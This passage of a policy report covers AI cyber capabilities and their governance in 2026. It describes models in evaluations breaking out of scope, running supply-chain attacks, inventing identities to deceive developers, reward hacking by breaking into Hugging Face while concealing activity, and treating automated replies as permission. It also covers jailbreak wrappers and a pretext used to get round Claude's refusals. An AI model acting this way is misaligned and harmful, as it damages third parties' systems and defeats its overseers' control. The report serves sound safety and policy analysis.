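It is less certain how far that discipline extends. OpenAI says it built no honeypot exercises to prepare Astra for this test, so Astra's score is some evidence that penalties for cheating elsewhere carried over. GPT-6 Cyber may have had more direct practice. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing the news site CyberScoop, says the model's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, the incident that prompted OpenAI to create the honeypot. A model trained on something so close to the test should do well on it, but might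 do less well when given a different kind of opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI also notes that the honeypot covers only two planted services.

### Astra and the simulated supply chain

The AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to solve difficult cyber challenges in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so no real systems were at risk, and the cyber classifiers were off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people install) without being asked. The rate was 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Along the way, Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to dispute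 accurate security reviews.

This is the opposite of what OpenAI's own tests found, as the table shows. All figures are percentages.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym honeypot | A substantial attack on the decoy | 55.4 | 0 |
| Action denied by a reviewing model | Retrying the action or getting round the reviewer | 5 | 0 |
| Warning or access error at work | Looking for a way round it | 64 | 19 |
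| Office tasks, no confirmation policy | Any unauthorised or damaging outcome | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | A flag for serious misconduct | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| AISI's simulated internet | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3 | 29.2 |

Greater skill could account for some of the difference, because AISI's figure counts completed attacks and so, like the cyber models' completion rates, reflects both willingness and skill. If both models began an attack in 35% of runs, but Sol finished 18% of its attacks and Astra finished 83%, they would complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs despite being equally willing to leave their scope. AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned activities in general at a higher rate, but several of those, such as building a false identity that developers will trust, also take skill.

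The wording of the task had a very large effect. In earlier AISI results reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. In a group of runs chosen because trouble was likely, Astra considered scope in its written reasoning every time but still often went ahead.

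Astra also tended to ask for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took that as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. OpenAI trains Astra to get a user's approval before consequential actions. This looks like an imperfect version of that habit, because Astra asked but then accepted an answer that a careful employee would not rely on.

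AISI regards the model's awareness of the simulation as the main weakness of the results. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes spotted real errors in them. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that nobody can be hurt, the 29.2% figure would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves outside a simulation. The same doubt applies to the good results. Apollo Research gave little weight to the low rates of misconduct it saw, because Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting.

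Astra's attacks required cyber skill, but no published evidence shows that cyber training led to them. Even if OpenAI gave Astra some security exercises, AISI did not compare it with a copy trained without them, so we can't tell whether the exercises contributed to the attacks.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke out of their test environment and into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI said the evaluation prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation, and that it had turned off the production classifiers to measure the models' full ability. The environment had no open internet connection, only an internal server from which models could install software packages.

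The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* reports that they then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They had concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions to ExploitGym, and in one case a model combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that roughly 700 agents took part, and that they communicated with each other and tried to conceal what they were doing.

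OpenAI at first said the models aimed to cheat on the benchmark by taking its solutions. METR, which investigated in August, concluded that the attack seemed to have more to do with finding out how the scorer worked than with stealing answers. On either account, the models were reward hacking, because they pursued a good score by illegitimate means. An ordinary coding model might cheat by altering a unit test, but these models had the skill to look for the answers on another company's computers.

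Specialised cyber training was not responsible for the conduct of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. Shivam, in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6-Cyber took no part, and Yeni Şafak reports the same of Astra. We could blame any security exercises in Sol's general training only if we knew that an equally skilled model trained without them would have stayed where it was.

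OpenAI was also testing the models with reduced refusals. Reducing refusals makes a model more willing to attack its assigned targets, but might also weaken its restraint towards other systems. The honeypot results for GPT-6 Cyber suggest that this loss of restraint is avoidable, since that model refuses very little and almost never goes beyond its assigned targets.

### The same failures without cyber training

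Anthropic's accidents provide better evidence, because the company has said more about which models it did not train for cyber. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during capture-the-flag exercises that were all built by the same outside partner. Each model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

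In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

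In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it, assuming the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. Anthropic had tried to limit this model's cyber skill during training. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of these situations and tested newer models. When the exercise could be solved only by going out of scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved in these ways about 30% of the time. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks, so omitting such training is not enough to keep a model in scope. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, which suggests that a developer can improve a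 model's conduct without giving up a strong general model.

These rates come from situations designed to go wrong, in which the model is told to attack something but has no legitimate way to succeed. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but unclear limits also arise in real security work. OpenAI describes an AISI exercise in which agents had live internet access so that they could download tools. The prompt listed the target networks and several forbidden systems. AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks. Of the 19 events it identified, two involved Sol and the rest involved another developer's models.

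Anthropic searched its training for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, a model's habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. It found examples during reinforcement learning but no single cause. The habit did not become more common as training went on. We would expect it to if the training tasks directly rewarded it. Adding more alignment exercises to the reinforcement learning made the habit rarer on a test kept out of training, which may partly explain why the newer models do better.

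## Training for harm by criminals, states and users of open models

Almost all the training described so far had a legitimate purpose, even when the resulting model could also help an attacker. But anyone who knows how to retrain an open-weight model can train it for misuse. How much would a criminal or a hostile state gain from doing so, compared with using the best model they can get?

### OpenAI's attempt at the worst case

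Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025, OpenAI studied how an attacker might retrain it for harm. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with skilled staff and a seven-figure computing budget who could retrain a model but could not build one as good from scratch. The researchers retrained the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods. They call this malicious fine-tuning, and they kept the resulting models private.

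They first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model's general ability held up.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to research questions on the web and to spot errors in laboratory protocols, among other tasks. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human experts. The retrained model still did worse than experts at debugging protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the others. It was generally the strongest open model on these tests, but the researchers had not retrained the other open models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with them.

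For cyber, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. Its score on the professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, four of which OpenAI rated as easy, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers compared the cyber results only with o3's, so the study doesn't show how the retrained model ranked against other open models at hacking.

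OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the "High" level in either domain even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

### Why the cyber training added so little

The gain was small even though similar exercises raised the largest CTF-Dojo model's average score by almost ten points. Wallace and colleagues point out that the two things that helped most in biology, web access and the removal of refusals, could do little here. The original model never refused their cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The retrained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

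Most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with security. It misjudged how long commands would take, struggled with its tools, made poor use of hints and gave up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on long practical tasks, so a few hundred more exercises added little. This supports the view that much of a model's hacking ability depends on general competence.

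Imitating successful attempts by a precursor of o3 did not help either, and no other method the team tried added more than four percentage points. An attacker could also let the model retry each task many times. The researchers estimated the effect with

$$\text{pass@}k=100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

where pass@k is the percentage of tasks solved within k attempts, p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α describes how independent the attempts are. If α were 1 and p were 20%, seven attempts would be enough to pass 75%. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on professional challenges, because a task that defeats the model once will often defeat it again. Someone searching public source code for flaws could afford that many attempts. Someone attacking a live network would risk discovery long before then.

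The study may still understate what a determined attacker could achieve. The training set was small and had no examples of real zero-days, which a military hacking unit could have from its own operations. The software that connected the model to its tools was also fairly simple. The base model could not break into even the easy test networks unaided, so a stronger one might gain more.

### What newer open models change

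Much stronger base models are now available. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two leading Chinese open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On short tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that February. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks. On the network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when new. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore greater than the headline range.

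AISI matched the open models with closed ones that came out before Mythos Preview, so its estimate doesn't show how soon an open model will reach that level. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives a partial answer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in July, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. But on ExploitBench it achieved full code execution for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models averaged 20. Open models seem to be catching up faster at attacking weak networks than at writing exploits.

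Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Yet Z.ai called the cyber capabilities "emergent" in the title of its announcement. Z.ai evidently trained for some of this skill, but its general coding exercises may have produced much of the rest.

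GLM-5.3 suggests that post-training can improve an open model's cyber skill far more than it did in OpenAI's experiment, if the base model is strong and the developer trains on a larger scale. An attacker can also download GLM-5.3 with the security training already done. Z.ai delayed publishing the parameters by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, but acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model afterwards.

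Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports Irregular's independent test of the published version of GLM-5.3. The model refused none of the 13 multi-stage attack scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In a separate test of finding flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source code, the model's memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. The model might therefore do worse on unfamiliar software.

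Open models do work on real systems, though. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in live networks.

### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, has ranked open and closed models together. Its index, described in Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), is the average of two scores:

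$$\text{CWI}=\frac{\text{VRS}+\text{KCAS}}{2}$$

The vulnerability research score (VRS) measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled programs. The kill chain attainment score (KCAS) measures how far it gets when attacking a defended test network, with and without a stolen login. The table shows six of the 18 models from the first edition, in August 2026.

| Model | Type | VRS | KCAS | Index |
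|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Closed | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 27 | 47 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Closed, purpose-trained | 23 | 45 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | 13 | 34 | 23 |

GPT-5.5-Cyber, the only purpose-trained model of the six, ranked below a newer general model from the same company and slightly below two open models. By 28 October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models. Claude Opus 5 was now first, although Anthropic says it avoided training that model on cyber tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model in the same family as GLM-5.3, was seventh. Its attack score was 70, compared with 47 for the previous best Chinese model and 86 for the best US model.

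The VRS is the weaker half of the index because it depends on only two programs, one with a planted flaw and one with a genuine flaw. Booz Allen says both open and closed models scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, which is hard to reconcile with eight models' VRS of zero. Only Anthropic's leading models found the genuine flaw.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI in a test by the security company A Security. The test used planted flaws, which might explain this surprising result if such flaws are much easier to find.

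The gap may also be narrowing on simulated networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports a test by the evaluation company Vals in which a DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives and OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol met 81%. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with Sol, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with DeepSeek.

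Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. According to ExecutiveBiz, it published its report alongside a new product, Vellox Labs Guile, which leads attacking AI agents away from real systems. This is a reason to give the test scores more weight than the company's forecast that most models will be able to carry out a full intrusion within six months.

### Hacking models for sale

Criminals have bought and sold supposed hacking models since at least 2023. The best known, WormGPT, appeared that summer. The email security company SlashNext reported that it was based on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and that its seller claimed to have trained it on material about malware. SlashNext asked it for a fraudulent email and found the result persuasive. If the seller was telling the truth, WormGPT was an early case of misuse-enabling training. But GPT-J was a weak model, and writing a convincing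 email takes little technical skill.

The original seller closed WormGPT within weeks of the publicity, but others kept using the name. In 2025 the network security company Cato Networks examined two later versions and found that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. Both relied on hidden instructions that told the model to ignore its usual rules. Cato thought that some sellers might also have trained their models further, but it could document only the instructions.

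That seems typical. The security company Trend Micro concluded in 2024 that most criminal offerings were front ends that passed disguised requests to somebody else's commercial model. FraudGPT, another product from 2023, was boldly advertised, but there is no good public evidence that its seller had trained a model. Buyers can't easily tell whether a seller has trained its own model, and sellers have good reason to exaggerate. Selling a tool for crime may be illegal whether or not the seller trained the model inside it.

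These products mainly offered a model that wouldn't refuse. Open models now provide this for free, because people have published "uncensored" versions of many of them and some of the strongest rarely refuse cyber tasks even without modification. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said in June 2026 that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. He also said much of the AI-written malware found in real attacks wasn't very good.

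### What states and contractors are known to have done

The best-documented state campaign used a general-purpose model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

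The attackers got round Claude's refusals by pretending to be a security company doing authorised tests. They mostly used ordinary security tools, directed by software they had built around the model. Some of the passwords Claude listed as obtained did not work, so people still had to check its results. Anthropic discovered the campaign and closed the accounts, which it could not have done if the attackers had run an open model on their own computers.

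Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government in 2026 used open-source AI agents. Booz Allen attributes what may be the same attack to suspected Chinese state actors. In 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that used an open Qwen model to generate commands. The team attributed the malware, with moderate confidence, to a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. Neither case appears to have involved specially trained models.

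There is some evidence that states have retrained models, but for purposes other than hacking. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had fine-tuned an early version of Meta's Llama on military material to produce ChatBIT, a model for intelligence work and answering military questions. The same method could produce a hacking model, but ChatBIT isn't evidence that China has built one.

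The US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. The public announcements described national security work in general terms, and OpenAI's mentioned cyber defence, but none described an order for an offensive model. That November, Forbes reported a contract worth up to $12.6 million between US Cyber Command and Twenty, a start-up that develops AI for offensive operations. Twenty's job advertisements mentioned tools for coordinating AI agents. Such tools can work with existing models and need not involve training a new one.

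The contractor Booz Allen argues that the United States should "aggressively develop" AI agents for authorised offensive operations. The company could win some of that work, and its advice doesn't show that the government has a programme to train a model for such operations.

The public record therefore shows states using existing models, sometimes retraining them, and paying for software that directs them, but not training a frontier model for cyber offence. This is weak evidence that no state has done so, because such a programme would be secret.

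### Which route would a harmful actor choose?

| Route | What it requires | What it offers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a closed general model | An account and a cover story | A very capable model at once | The developer can refuse, monitor and ban |
| Use an open general model | Rented or owned computers | Privacy and few refusals | Its skill trails the best closed models |
| Retrain an open model | Training staff and suitable exercises | Better performance on chosen tasks | Gains may be small |
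| Copy a stronger model's outputs | Many of its answers and a model to train | Some of its skill at low cost | The stronger model may refuse the most useful requests |
| Steal a trained model | An insider or a successful break-in | Frontier skill without outside screening | Developers guard the parameters |
| Build a model | A large team, data and computing power | Full control | High cost and a long wait |

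Using an existing model is the obvious choice for most criminals. Improving the software around the model may also help them more than retraining it. Booz Allen found that a Claude Sonnet model rivalled Claude Mythos when paired with software designed for attacks, although Sonnet 5 alone ranked 15th of the 18 models tested.

It is uncertain how much cyber skill an actor could gain by copying another model. A White House memorandum from April 2026 claimed that models copied without permission do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this is no longer always true, citing the cyber skill of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model.

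The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that copying could explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training the model on Fable 5's outputs, which would contain few exploits to learn from because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for offensive help. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Claude Opus 4.8 also almost never completed an exploit on the same benchmark, a result that can be explained without copying. GLM-5.2 shows that an open model need not be weak at cyber. CAISI found that its cyber skill matched a US model from February 2026, while its overall ability matched one from December 2025, so if Z.ai copied US models, the copying did not make GLM-5.2 weaker at cyber than it was overall.

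Stealing a frontier model would offer the largest immediate gain in skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to take over "Zero Energy", the hardened test network, which had no human defenders. A thief could make many such attempts unseen, but would still need powerful servers.

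Building a model from scratch makes sense only for a state or a large company. It would have to train a strong general model before specialising it in hacking. Starting from GLM-5.3 would save most of that work.

Retraining is most attractive to an actor with something that the original developer lacked. A criminal might have a narrow task to repeat thousands of times, and the privilege-escalation experiment showed that training on such a task can greatly improve a small model at low cost. An intelligence agency might have a private collection of working exploits, but no published experiment shows how much a strong open model would gain from training on such a collection.

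## Rules triggered by what a model can do

Many rules apply when a model reaches a capability threshold. Somebody decides in advance how much skill in an area such as hacking would be dangerous and what safeguards it would require, and the developer then tests each model. A model that reaches the threshold needs the safeguards, whether or not the developer sought or expected the skill. If a rule applied only to developers who meant to build a hacking model, a regulator would need training records and internal messages that outsiders almost never see.

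Companies wrote the first of these rules for themselves. The European Union and several American states have since turned parts of them into law.

### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cyber. A model is High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The framework covers severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

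OpenAI uses both test scores and human judgement to decide a model's level. It first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. A panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for more evidence, such as attacks by human experts. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under the framework, OpenAI should test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses requests, with the best available software around it, and should treat even that result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

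A High model needs secure storage while OpenAI develops it, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against its own misconduct before large-scale use inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The 2025 text also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard.

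The framework doesn't require OpenAI to avoid or reduce hacking skill in its models. OpenAI can deliberately train a model for hacking, as it did with GPT-6 Cyber, if the safeguards are good enough. One safeguard OpenAI accepts is giving the model only to people it trusts, which is the reasoning behind the Daybreak tiers.

The developer's aims matter in one small way. A model fine-tuned from one below the High level ordinarily needs no new safeguards unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. Training chosen to raise cyber skill is surely such a reason. But OpenAI promises to publish facts about a model's development only if they were decisive in its choice to release the model, so it could train for a skill without disclosing that aim.

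The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also pointed out that a model might make human attackers far more effective before it automated their work. The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude is a fair example, because people still directed it.

### Treating Astra as Critical

OpenAI first applied the Critical level in August 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra.

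According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It put stronger barriers between the internet and any program that runs model-written code, with the strictest controls for Astra and the cyber models. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to stop the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

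The threshold was only part of the reason for these measures. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to that incident. The new monitoring applied to training and tests with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra finding added monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, for any purpose. We therefore can't tell from this case whether a threshold alone would make a company stop training.

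On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones from Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two zero-days while doing so. In assessments led by experts, it started from a web page, escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether it had trained Astra for such work, but under the framework that would not have changed the decision.

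OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release two days later. By then OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse 91.5% of test requests that tried to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI initially let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that its safeguards might also interrupt other customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

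OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. Ten days later OpenAI restarted the large training run. Smaller-scale training had continued under stricter controls while the large run was stopped. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra under the old framework.

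The 2025 text called for a halt until a standard existed. OpenAI's first finding was only that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it set new requirements for training environments before it restarted the large run. It apparently never published a standard. The text doesn't require publication, so OpenAI may have complied, but outsiders can't check.

OpenAI seems not to have finished rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest one published. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that a framework for this was still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, described separate protections for research, internal use and public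 release.

### Google DeepMind's early warning, and Anthropic's missing threshold

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has a cyber threshold. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm. Google sets a lower alert level so that it can prepare before a model reaches the threshold. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level but not the threshold. Google tests models during development, but most of the safeguards against misuse apply at release.

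How early should the alert come? If T is the threshold, v the fastest plausible rise in score per month, t the number of months between tests and e the measurement error, then

$$\text{alert level}\le T-(vt+e)$$

If the threshold is 80 points, scores rise by up to 6 points a month, tests are two months apart and the error is 5 points, the alert level should be no higher than 80 − (12 + 5) = 63. The weak point is the estimate of how fast scores rise. A margin based on progress before Mythos Preview would have been far too small for that model's jump in exploit writing.

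The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 has formal thresholds for areas such as biological weapons and automated AI research, but apparently none for cyber offence. Anthropic amends the policy often, so later versions may differ. The company still kept Mythos Preview off general sale and put strong classifiers on Fable 5. It made these decisions model by model, and a customer or regulator could not have predicted them from a written cyber threshold.

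### What the laws require

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The usual trigger is therefore computing power, with tests of skill coming afterwards. A common estimate of training compute is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

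where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 4 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, this gives about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the EU figure. A small model like the one that Normann and colleagues retrained for privilege escalation would escape the presumption. So, usually, would someone who retrains a large open model, because the Commission's guidance generally treats a person who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

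For models above the compute threshold, duties can begin during training. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development as well as its use. The voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, lists cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. This risk includes lowering barriers for attackers and automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

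The EU rules also come closest to requiring developers to disclose their aims. The technical documentation must explain the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the model is designed to optimise for. Developers give it to the EU's AI Office on request, so the public may never see it. A deliberate cyber programme ought to appear in this documentation. However, a developer could try to explain what the model optimises for by giving a formula for its training reward, which would reveal nothing about the training tasks.

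California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so the act applies to some models before release. Catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step might fall outside that definition.

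SB 53 requires a developer to publish a model's intended uses, but not the skills it trained the model to have. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have avoided cyber training might break that rule if the claim made its model seem safer than it was.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California generally gives 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 may differ from these laws on cyber offence, training and disclosure.

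Developers have begun writing single documents that cover several of these laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that applies the company's practices to SB 53 and the EU Code and includes cyber offence.

| Rule | Is cyber offence covered? | When do duties begin? | Must the developer disclose that it sought the skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, at two levels | During development, with more before release | Only if decisive for release |
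| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Yes | Testing in development, most safeguards at release | No |
| Anthropic's policy (February 2026) | Apparently no formal threshold | No cyber trigger | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | During training | To the AI Office on request, in general terms |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Mostly at release, some for internal use | No |
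| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | From January 2027, much as in California | No |

California has also used older law against a developer, suing OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims of public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. If the state wins, developers could be liable for carelessly testing a model they never released, without a court having to decide whether they had sought the model's skill.

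### The export directive of June 2026

The US government has also acted against particular models. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer rather than sort users by nationality. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

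According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow, said it also affected other models, and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers that the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act lets the department inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concerned particular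 customers, whereas this order shut out every foreign national.

If Just Security is right about the legal basis, it is not obvious how a method of getting help with software flaws would count as an activity involving weapons of mass destruction. The government may have had evidence it did not share, or may have relied on another legal power. Some people suspected it was singling out Anthropic, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. The secrecy makes that suspicion hard to confirm or dismiss.

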